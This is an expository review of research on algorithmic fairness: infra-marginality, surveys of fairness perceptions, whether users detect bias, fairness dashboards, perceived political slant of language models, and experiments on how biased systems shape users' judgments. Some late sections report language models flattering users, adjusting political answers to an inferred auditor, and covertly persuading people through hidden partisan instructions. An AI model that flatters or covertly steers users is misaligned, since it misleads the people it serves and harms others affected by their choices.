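A model can be less accurate for one group without treating that group differently. Suppose a model correctly estimates each patient's chance of having cancer and flags everyone above 50%. Every patient in group A has a chance of either 12% or 88%, and every patient in group B has a chance of either 22% or 78%. The model applies the same rule to both groups, but it will correctly classify 88% of group A and 78% of group B because group B's cases are harder to predict.

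Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the cutoff, here 50%, and a group's error rate depends partly on how far its members are from that cutoff. A gap in error rates therefore isn't enough to show that a model applies different standards to two groups.

Tong and colleagues tested whether people take such differences into account. In one of their questions, a hospital uses AI to detect cancer. A model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate. There is three times as much training data for Race A, and nobody knows how the two groups are distributed in the population. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

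| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Difference kept | 88% | 78% |

The survey had 28 questions of this kind, each pairing one of seven descriptions of the separate models' accuracy with one of four descriptions of the training data. All 85 participants answered every question.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated the two equal systems as fairer than the unequal one. When they had no information about the separate models, they preferred equality at the higher level. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. Its lead over equality at the average was statistically significant, but its lead over equality at the higher level in most cases was not.

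Participants may have disliked the 83% system because it improves accuracy for Race B by reducing it for Race A, so their dislike doesn't necessarily show that they accept inequality. The comparison with the 88% system is more surprising, because that system improves accuracy for Race B without reducing it for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' accuracy as a reference point and judged the final systems against it. Participants may also have doubted that a system could reach 88% for Race B when a model built specifically for that group reached only 78%.

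The amount of training data also affected the ratings. Participants most clearly favored keeping the difference in accuracy when the group with lower accuracy had more data. A shortage of data can't explain the lower accuracy then, so harder cases are a more plausible cause. When that group had less data, as in the cancer question above, ratings of the three systems didn't differ significantly. This fits the idea that people are less willing to accept a gap that better data collection might close.

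Tong and colleagues wanted participants who understood how the amount of data can affect a model, so they recruited through a university department of electrical engineering and computer science, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of the 85 participants, 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. They were not typical members of the public, and people without that knowledge might not see a shortage of data as an explanation at all.

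The final sample also included only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. Of the rest, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded 109 for reasons such as answering too quickly or giving inconsistent answers to repeated questions. The statistical tests treated the ratings as if they came from separate groups of people, though the same people gave all of them, so the significance levels are only approximate.

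Srivastava and colleagues kept accuracy equal and varied who received positive predictions, while Tong and colleagues varied accuracy and gave no information about the predictions. Their findings don't directly contradict each other, because a person could consistently want equal selection rates in the first case and accept unequal accuracy in the second.

### Whose opinions the studies record

*The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves, 2023) reviewed 283 studies to see how researchers study people's views of algorithms. The studies came from 200 papers published at FAccT and at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. About 92% of the studies observed participants only once, for a few minutes to a few hours. Such studies can record a first reaction to a scenario, but not how someone feels after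 months of dealing with a system.

Only 23 of the studies took place where people would normally use the technology, and all of those appeared at CHI. FAccT studies were less likely than CHI studies to involve the general public and more likely to involve people who build or research such systems.

Eighty-six studies used crowd workers. Earlier research found that workers on Mechanical Turk tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population. In Srivastava and colleagues' sample, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the population. This difference could easily affect opinions about race and criminal justice. Srivastava and colleagues found similar support for demographic parity among liberals (80%) and conservatives (74%) in the crime scenario, but with about 19 conservatives, they could have missed a fairly large difference.

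Most of the evidence also comes from a few countries. Among the 180 studies whose location van Berkel and colleagues could determine, 97 had only US participants. Two had participants from South America, and none had any from Africa. Only 12.4% of all the studies reported participants' race, so readers often can't tell whether the people most likely to face discrimination took part.

Research on other questions of fairness suggests that judgments vary by place. Van Berkel and colleagues cite a study of children in seven societies. Children in all seven came to reject arrangements that gave them less than another child, but those in only three also came to reject arrangements that gave them more. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people from 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Their choices fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters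 with different priorities. Critics say the experiment's dilemmas were too simple to represent real accidents, and choices about crashes differ greatly from decisions about hiring or bail. Still, these results make it risky to assume that a preference among US crowd workers holds everywhere.

The most consistent finding is that people's views of an algorithm seem to depend on the decision it makes. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), published by the Brookings Institution, draws this conclusion from earlier research, but finds the evidence unclear on whether those views differ between demographic groups or change when people receive an explanation.

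### Should the majority's view decide?

Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof*, disputes Srivastava and colleagues' argument that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. If most people are prejudiced, Cooper objects, that metric will reflect their prejudice. Cooper also points out that the argument assumes people are good judges of fairness and largely agree about it. In the US debate over affirmative action, supporters see preferences for historically excluded groups as a way to make opportunities fairer, while some white opponents call them reverse discrimination. A survey can show how many people hold each view, but it can't determine which view is right.

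The experiments give clear evidence of self-interest, but less evidence of prejudice. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, 80.6% of participants considered a model fair when it didn't use race and granted bail to more Black than white defendants, compared with 51.2% when it favored white defendants. The difference was not statistically significant, and if anything it suggests concern about discrimination against Black people. Only ten of the 502 participants explained their choice by which group did worse, including one who said that, as a white American, they chose the model that was more accurate for white people. Participants may not admit to prejudice in a survey, so their explanations can't rule it out.

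Defenders of these surveys can reply that a system needs the consent of the people it governs. Tong and colleagues argue that a technically fair system also needs legitimacy and the trust of the communities it affects. Without that trust, it may fail. Wang and colleagues mention an algorithm for predicting juvenile delinquency in St. Paul, Minnesota, which failed after a public outcry over possible bias against children of color. The risk of such failures is a good reason to find out what people think before introducing a system, but a weaker reason to let their ratings determine the metric, since people can accept an unfair system, especially if it benefits them.

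Researchers could also give more weight to the views of those most at risk. Cooper suggests that the choice of metric might depend more on the views of the community it affects most. Suppose 900 people who will never face a system rate it 5 out of 7 on average, and 100 who will face it rate it 2. The average is 4.7, but it falls to 3.5 if the two groups count equally. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Wang and colleagues' results show that people subject to a system have interests of their own.

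Affected people can also do more than give ratings. Woodruff and colleagues held five-hour workshops with 44 people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were Black, Hispanic or of mixed race, or had low incomes and little formal education. Most had barely heard of algorithmic unfairness, but they were deeply concerned once they learned about it. They often expected companies to fix it regardless of its source, an expectation the rating experiments did not cover. Participants knew that the workshops were held at Google and that most of the researchers worked there, so some may have softened their criticism.

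Choosing participants by race or income alone may not capture the range of opinions. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions significantly affected which information people thought a bail algorithm could fairly use. They recommend considering several kinds of diversity when choosing members of oversight bodies.

Harrison and colleagues give ratings a more modest role. They want data scientists to disclose their design decisions, including whether to use a model at all, so that experts and the public can debate them. Surveys can then show where people disagree and which objections a metric misses, while a body that has to give reasons makes the decision. But researchers usually told participants in these surveys the error rates, whereas an applicant or a defendant usually sees only one decision.

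## Do people notice bias when it is there?

A rejected applicant who sees only her own result may miss a bias that exists or suspect one that doesn't. Overbye-Thompson and Rice (2025), in *Understanding how users may work around algorithmic bias*, distinguish four cases, depending on whether a bias exists and whether users perceive it. The hiring company could produce all four:

| | Applicants perceive a bias | Applicants perceive no bias |
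|---|---|---|
| A bias exists | The video software mishears one dialect far more than others, and its speakers complain | The ranking passes 20% of men and 14% of women, and no applicant knows the rates |
| No bias exists | The ranking passes 17% of men and 17% of women, but a rejected woman thinks it favors men | The system deletes one application in fifty at random, and nobody complains |

An engineer would miss the dialect problem if the test recordings didn't include that dialect, but applicants would mention it in interviews. Interviews wouldn't reveal the unequal pass rates, which the engineer can calculate from the logs. When the pass rates are equal, the engineer would rightly find no difference but wouldn't learn that the rejected woman has stopped applying. A survey would record her suspicion without showing that it was mistaken. Both approaches could miss the harm from the random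 deletions, because the groups fare equally and nobody has complained.

The scheme assumes that someone can determine whether a bias exists, but the answer can depend on the metric. For example, a Black defendant who thought COMPAS was biased would be right if bias is measured by error rates, but wrong if it is measured by precision.

Overbye-Thompson and Rice focus mainly on workarounds, the ways people adapt to a system they think treats them badly. For example, an applicant might replace her first name with an initial. This could help if the ranking penalizes women's names, but not if the fault lies elsewhere. The framework is theoretical, so we can't tell from it how common each case is.

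### A hiring experiment with all four cases

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) counted all four cases in an online experiment with 260 German speakers. Participants helped fill two jobs, manager and software developer. For each job they saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, a name, an age, a short career history and a score that an algorithm had supposedly calculated.

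The researchers had created the applicants in pairs with equal qualifications. Half the participants saw nearly equal scores within each pair. The other half saw scores 10% lower for applicants with Turkish names than for their German counterparts, and none of the Turkish applicants reached the final selection. All participants then answered whether the algorithm had favored German applicants.

| Scores | Reported a bias toward Germans | Reported none |
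|---|---|---|
| Biased | 54 | 76 |
| Unbiased | 15 | 115 |

Of the people who saw biased scores, 58% missed the bias, and 12% of those who saw unbiased scores reported bias anyway. Some of the 54 correct answers may therefore have been guesses. If 12% of people would report bias whatever they saw, about 34% of those shown biased scores actually noticed it. The question also mentioned German applicants, which may have prompted people who hadn't yet thought about ethnicity.

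Participants changed the biased scores more than the unbiased ones, but those who made the largest changes were no more likely to report a bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some people corrected individual scores that looked wrong without recognizing the pattern. Dissatisfaction with the final selection was more closely linked to reporting a bias. In the manager round, 52% of dissatisfied participants reported the bias, compared with 23% of satisfied ones.

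People with more negative feelings toward Turkish people were less likely to report a bias toward Germans. But this analysis covered all 260 participants, including the 130 for whom "no" was the right answer, so it can't distinguish people who failed to see discrimination from people who were reluctant to call anything discrimination. Negative feelings also explained only about 5% of the variation in answers.

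Perceived fairness can differ even when the bias is the same. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judged risk assessments as less fair when they came from an algorithm than from a human, even if the two were equally accurate and biased. People can also misjudge how much a biased system influences them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the measured influence was the same.

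### Judging a system by its training data

Users who don't know a system's error rates might still be able to judge its training data. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 769 people, reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*. They made 12 versions of a prototype that recognizes emotions in faces and showed participants examples of its training images.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes an experiment in which the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. A model trained on such images could learn to use race to infer emotion. In another experiment, a race could be missing, so that participants saw only white faces in both categories. For the last experiment, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five sets of images: happy Black and sad white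 faces, happy white and sad Black faces, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. They asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

In all three experiments, most participants noticed no bias. In the third, Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice it, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. This suggests that they were reacting to a negative portrayal of their own group rather than checking whether the data were balanced.

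People noticed bias more when they saw the prototype make mistakes. If it misread Black people's emotions and classified white people's correctly, participants judged it by those results and ignored the training images. This is partly reasonable, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a cognitive limitation. A person could see that every sad face was Black without knowing this would affect how the system treats anyone. Skewed data also don't always produce an equally skewed model, as the earlier comparison of four datasets with their classifiers showed. Still, a company that publishes its training images can't rely on the public to find the problems in them.

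### Reading a fairness dashboard

People may do better if someone has already measured the bias for them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with FairAware, a dashboard for checking a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. It displays four metrics for each group:

- the group's suggestion rate compared with the average
- its rate divided by that of the most privileged group, as in the four-fifths guideline
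- how often similar candidates get the same result
- how often a result would change if, for example, a woman were a man

The dashboard combines these into an overall score, and users can change the weights. The researchers invented the 10,000 candidates in the data and built in biases by age, gender and language, so they could check participants' answers.

The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each chose an attribute, such as gender, and named the group with the most bias against it. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". Participants who spent longer on the task did better, and those who succeeded were younger on average. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

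Participants also took a nine-question test of how well they understood the dashboard. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. Test scores didn't predict who found the right group. Verheyden and colleagues explain that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, so participants can find one without knowing what the metrics mean.

The small gain may not reflect learning from the dashboard, because both tests used the same questions and no comparison group took them without using the dashboard. The first test also came after a nine-minute tutorial, so 39.6% is not what people knew when they arrived. However, a low result doesn't show that someone misunderstood each metric, because 72% of the points concerned the overall score.

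Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. How well they thought they understood the tool correlated more strongly with their previous familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). This is a problem for groups that choose a metric by discussion, because the most confident members may be wrong. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension checks before people's opinions count toward a decision.

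Even specialists can get these metrics backwards. The paper defines the ratio between groups so that values below 0.8 suggest discrimination. By that definition, it is correct to believe that a high ratio means the algorithm is fair, but the paper later gives this belief as an example of a misunderstanding.

### When perception is the measure

Researchers can check a dashboard user's answer against a known bias, but they often have no such standard for political slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall therefore asked Americans to directly compare the slant of anonymous answers from different language models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, covering 24 models and 30 political topics.

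*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived it in models from seven. The Democrats' ratings are especially informative because people usually notice a bias more readily when it goes against their own views. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a perceived slant four times as large as that of Google's models. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

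The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral, which reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and increased readers' trust in the answers. On the death penalty, for example, an Alibaba model without this instruction produced a case for abolition that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model with the instruction generated strong arguments for both sides.

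Hall warned that readers may perceive a correct statement as slanted and a false one as neutral. If a model correctly names the winner of a disputed election, the loser's supporters may think it biased. A company that trained its models only to reduce perceived slant could make them vague about the result. The problem is smaller for issues like the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and disagree about values. Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant, and that a neutral stance can itself favor the status quo.

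Most models also lean left in tests without human readers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used 20 role-play scenarios to score eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.81, but its scores had a standard deviation of 30.83. This gives a standard error of 6.9 (30.83/√20), so the average was not reliably different from zero. Readers in the 2025 survey had rated models from Grok's maker, xAI, as the second most left-leaning. The studies used different questions and may have used different versions of Grok, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

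A model's slant can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports 30,990 responses from six models, all of which leaned left on three different tests. Their scores shifted strongly when the prompt indicated that the person asking was a conservative Republican. Readers in the survey judged answers that the models had not written for them, so a conservative whose chatbot has inferred their politics may see less slant in everyday use.

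### How users look for bias

Users sometimes investigate a system on their own. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) describes how Twitter users found a racial bias in the site's image cropping that the company's tests had missed. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues studied how people do this. They watched 23 people look for bias in Google Images, asked them to keep a diary of possible cases for 14 days, and then held four workshops, each with three to five participants, to discuss some of the reports.

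Participants usually began with a suspicion based on their own lives, the news or a film. Eleven mentioned their own identity. A plus-size participant noticed that pictures of a "group of people" showed few body sizes, and a bisexual participant wanted to see more weddings between women. Participants also noticed things the researchers had not anticipated, such as the lack of disabled people in wedding pictures.

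Participants then tested their suspicions by comparing searches. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood". Others found that pictures of nagging mostly showed women, so they tried "nagging man" but still couldn't get pictures of men nagging.

This process could mislead participants. Some expected a bias and, with little or no evidence, concluded that it existed. One or two pictures of a particular kind of person convinced some participants that the results were diverse and others that they were unbalanced. Some also used the results to decide what the world was like. One participant saw mostly women in a set of pictures and concluded that the field must be mostly female. Someone who reasons this way can't find a bias, because they are comparing the results with a view of the world based on those same results.

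The diaries collected by DeVos and colleagues contained 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searches. In 77 reports, the participant described the problem as both harmful and related to an algorithm. The researchers paid $5 per report, up to $30, and encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about. The reports therefore show what people can find when they try, but not how often they notice bias in ordinary use or how often they are right.

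Working in groups gave participants a wider range of experience to draw on. When one workshop discussed search results that represented disability mainly with wheelchairs and canes, a participant described searching for information after a child in the family was diagnosed with autism. Groups also questioned doubtful reports. According to one report, YouTube kept recommending videos by or for men to someone interested in game design. The group wanted to know the person's age, gender and search history before blaming the algorithm. Another participant wondered whether pictures of white women with pierced ears had come from a jewelry advertisement rather than a search. The groups often couldn't identify the cause because the reports left out the information they needed.

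None of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative, so the study may have missed biases that such users would notice. User-driven auditing also works best for systems that people can query themselves, and a defendant, for example, can't rerun a court's risk tool with a different name.

### Who rates biased results as harmful

If experience guides what people notice, a company might want to recruit testers from the groups most at risk. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) examined this with 2,179 people in the United States in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*. Each participant rated the harm in four sets of image results on a seven-point scale. One set showed only men for "doctor" or "professor style", another showed only heterosexual couples for "weddings" or "romantic couples", and a third showed only white people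 for "babies" or "CEO". The fourth set was neutral and showed trees or flowers.

The table gives the percentage of people who rated each biased set as at least somewhat harmful. In each pair, the first figure is for people from marginalized groups and the second is for everyone else.

| Results showed | By gender | By sexual orientation | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | 69.1 / 45.2 | 67.1 / 56.5 | 54.9 / 61.6 |
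| Only heterosexual couples | 41.6 / 23.5 | 47.2 / 27.7 | 27.6 / 35.2 |
| Only white people | 74.5 / 56.0 | 75.9 / 61.6 | 62.9 / 66.2 |

After adjusting for other factors, Kingsley and colleagues found that people of marginalized genders had 1.56 to 1.89 times the odds of giving a harsher rating, and people of marginalized sexual orientations had 1.25 to 1.84 times the odds. Race made no significant difference for two of the sets, and people of marginalized races rated the heterosexual couples as less harmful. The researchers could not confidently explain the results for race, but they suggest that growing awareness of social bias may have made people of all races more sensitive to it.

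People who often experienced discrimination gave higher ratings, as did people with friends or family of marginalized genders or sexual orientations. Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference. A company that chooses testers only for their technical knowledge might therefore overlook harms that other people consider serious.

These ratings measure how serious people think a bias is, not whether they notice it. Of the 108 explanations from people who considered the results harmless, ten were that the pictures simply reflected society. The participants who gave this explanation may have noticed the imbalance. Another 47 explanations were that the search engine had worked as it should by returning relevant pictures. The statistical models covered only the biased sets, so they don't show whether people who gave high ratings would also have rated pictures of trees and flowers as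 more harmful.

### What one person can see

Misses and false alarms both limit what a company can learn from individual complaints. In the German hiring experiment, 78% of reported biases were real, but only because half the participants had seen biased scores. Suppose 1,000 people each use a different system, 100 of the systems are biased, and people report bias at the same rates as in the experiment. About 42 people would correctly report a bias and about 104 would report one that didn't exist, so only 29% of the reports would be right. If a person reported nothing, the chance that their system was biased would fall only from 10% to about 7%.

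Applicants have even less information than the participants in that experiment, who could compare eight candidates at once. Suppose a woman thinks the company is equally likely to pass 17% of applicants of each sex or to pass 20% of men and 14% of women. Her chance of rejection is 83% if the company is fair and 86% if it is biased. By Bayes' rule, a rejection raises the probability of bias from 50% to 0.86/(0.86 + 0.83), or 50.9%.

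Asking a few friends would hardly help someone notice the bias. Among 20 women, the expected number of interviews is 3.4 in the fair case and 2.8 in the biased one, and chance could easily hide that difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, someone would need results from a little over 600 men and 600 women.

Bias is easier to check for in image search than in speech recognition because a single page shows many results side by side. A person using speech recognition quickly notices repeated errors but doesn't know how well the software works for others. Gig workers managed by an algorithm face a similar problem, though DeVos and colleagues note that some have found inequities by using apps to compare their wages.

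## Experiments on what biased systems do to the people who use them

People can act on a bias they don't notice. A recruiter who works from a ranking that favors men may interview more men, but the company's records alone can't show that the ranking was the cause, because the recruiter might have favored men before the company bought the system.

Researchers can separate a system's influence from its users' existing prejudices by assigning people to systems at random. Suppose a company gives 100 recruiters no ranking, another 100 an even-handed ranking and another 100 a ranking that favors men, and asks all 300 to assess the same applications. Because the assignment is random, the three groups should start out about equally prejudiced. If men receive 50% of the interviews with the even-handed ranking and 65% with the biased one, the bias raised their share by 15 percentage points. If recruiters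 working without a ranking gave men 60% of the interviews, the even-handed ranking reduced a bias that recruiters already had, and the biased one added five percentage points to it.

### Biased recommendations in hiring

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants who passed over the fifth candidate therefore had to choose either both white candidates and one of the others, or one white candidate and both of the others.

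Each participant screened one set of résumés without recommendations and three sets with them. The researchers wrote the recommendations to be balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased ones favored white candidates about as often as three real language models had in a simulation, or reversed those rates. The severely biased ones always favored the same group. The table shows how often participants chose both white candidates.

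| Recommendations favoring white candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations given | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Half | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| About three-quarters | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| About one-quarter | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| None | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Participants followed the system's bias in whichever direction it went. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the system's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it in about 90% of decisions about high-status jobs.

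These percentages describe participants' choices, and the effect on an individual candidate is smaller. If 75% of participants pick both white candidates and the rest pick one of them, a white candidate has an 87.5% chance of an interview and a candidate from the other group has a 62.5% chance. Even the moderate bias, which came from real models, would therefore produce a ratio of 0.71, below the four-fifths guideline.

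The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up little by using the recommendations to break a tie. The system never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept a biased recommendation that was plainly wrong. Wilson and colleagues left out a third of the 2,300 decisions, either because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate or because of an error in the recommendations. Some comparisons weren't significant, such as the one between balanced recommendations and those that moderately favored white candidates for low-status jobs.

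Distrusting the system gave people only limited protection. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favor white candidates when the system always recommended non-white candidates than when they had no recommendations. This comparison was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations after screening candidates.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, such as a racial group with high or low status. Those who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. The evidence is weak, because task order interacted significantly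 with job status overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a person to review an AI system's decisions don't adequately address this influence. Earlier experiments are less consistent. Participants in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment changed biased scores more than unbiased ones, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that people reduced a system's bias in some studies and amplified it in others. Kaya's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI system's, and that more deliberation led to fairer results, though four minutes for five résumés leaves little time to deliberate.

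### Political opinions and budgets

A recruiter with no preference between two equal candidates has little reason to resist a recommendation. People might be harder to influence on politics, where many already have firm loyalties. Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) with 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and randomly assigned each participant to one version.

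In one task, participants rated their support for two obscure policies before and after discussing them with the model. One policy was popular with conservatives, such as covenant marriage, and the other with liberals, such as multifamily housing. When Democrats discussed a conservative policy, their odds of a larger shift to the right were 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one (regression coefficient 0.98; *e*<sup>0.98</sup> ≈ 2.7). On liberal policies, the conservative model multiplied these odds by about four in both parties.

 

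Five of the eight comparisons by party, model and type of policy were significant, and in three of those five, people moved away from their own party's usual position. The other three showed no effect. The conservative model didn't move Republicans on conservative policies, perhaps because they already supported them. The liberal model showed no effect on either party for liberal policies because the neutral model it was compared with also shifted both parties to the left, even without a partisan instruction.

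In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking with the conservative model, Democrats moved about 8.5% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans' services. Republicans who used the liberal model moved about as much the other way. Each combination of party, biased model and budget area was compared with the neutral model, and 12 of the 16 differences were significant.

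The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different considerations, such as citizens' safety in the conservative model's responses and an equitable society in the liberal model's. Because the bias was in emphasis, a fact-checker might find no errors in either model's responses.

About 54% of the people who used a biased model recognized the bias, and their answers shifted about as much as everyone else's. Noticing the bias might still offer some protection, because the groups were small and Fisher and colleagues asked about bias after the conversation, so the people the model had pushed hardest may have been the most likely to notice. Warning a randomly chosen group of participants beforehand would test this better. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in some comparisons, but the researchers hadn't assigned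 that knowledge at random either.

The experiment measured opinions immediately after an average of five exchanges with an old model instructed to take a side. A commercial chatbot with a milder slant might have less effect per conversation, though people may use it for years. Fisher and colleagues also note that some earlier experiments with biased autocomplete suggestions found an influence, while others found none.

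### Speech-recognition errors and self-esteem

A system can also affect how users feel about themselves. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Wenzel and colleagues asked 54 Black and 54 white people to try a new voice assistant over a video call. The assistant was a researcher playing prepared answers. Half the participants got errors in five of the 14 answers, and the other half in one. When someone asked for a song by Lionel Richie, for instance, the error-prone version played one by Adele.

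Black participants who encountered more errors were more self-conscious, felt less positive, and had lower self-esteem both as individuals and as members of their social groups. White participants were largely unaffected, although their individual self-esteem fell somewhat. The researchers suggest this is because a misunderstanding can remind Black users of stereotypes about how they speak, while white users are more likely to blame something else.

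Everyone in the error-prone group faced the same errors, so the experiment varied how often the assistant failed, not whether it favored one race. The result suggests that a system could satisfy a fairness metric by having equal error rates for Black and white users and might still leave Black users worse off, because the same error affects them more.

The gap in error rates between the two versions was larger than the usual gap between groups. Wenzel and colleagues based the higher rate on a measured word error rate of 35% for Black speakers, but the same research found a rate of 19% for white speakers, well above the experiment's lower rate of 7%. Word error rate also differs from the share of requests that fail, since an assistant can mishear a word and still play the right song. The effects were immediate, and the researchers planned a longer study in people's homes to see whether they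 build up.

Interviews and surveys suggest that people also have these feelings outside the laboratory. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which African American users felt that speech technology was not designed for them. The paper also suggests that people may continue to internalize such failures even when they can see that the system caused them.

### Effects on later judgments

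In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested whether people who use a biased system absorb its bias into their own judgment. If they do, the bias could also affect decisions they make without the system, and switching it off would not end the problem.

Researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their responses answered "sad" 65% of the time.

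The network amplified the bias because the labels it was trained on were inconsistent. Suppose the labels are random, but 53% of them are "sad". Nothing in the faces helps to predict the label, so the best a network can do is always answer "sad" and be right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, it always answered "sad". With accurate labels and the same small bias, the network's bias stayed at 3%.

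Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces with the biased network. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Their initial answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first 50 sets with the network and 61.4% in the last 50. Participants gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they were learning its bias, not just copying individual answers.

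People who saw answers from other humans didn't become significantly more biased. The stated source of the answers mattered as well as the answers themselves. Participants' own "sad" answers reached only 55.3% when they believed the network was a person, and 54.6% when they believed human answers came from AI.

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, affect a social judgment. Of the pictures it generated of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, viewed some of the generated pictures and then chose again. The share who chose a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. The share fell from 28.4% to 27.3% in a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, so the pictures added about seven points. The researchers report that a follow-up experiment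 replicated the finding.

This bias came from a real system, and each viewing lasted only 1.5 seconds. But participants answered a question about financial managers right after seeing pictures with that label, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. None of these experiments shows how long the effect lasts, a question Glickman and Sharot say needs further research.

People can learn from accurate systems too. In a task that involved judging the direction of moving dots, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. Correcting a biased model may therefore improve its users' own judgment as well as its output.

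### Satisfaction with flattering answers

Companies often ask users to rate a system's answers. High satisfaction is a reliable sign that a system does no harm only if users give lower ratings to answers with worse effects. Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively, tests directly whether they do.

A sycophantic model can favor the user over someone who isn't in the conversation, even if it flatters users from all social groups equally. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

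The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the flattering version, mostly on seven-point scales.

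| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. They also trusted the flattering model more, and described it and the critical model as objective about equally often. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extended the research to three experiments with 2,405 people and also found that a single interaction reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

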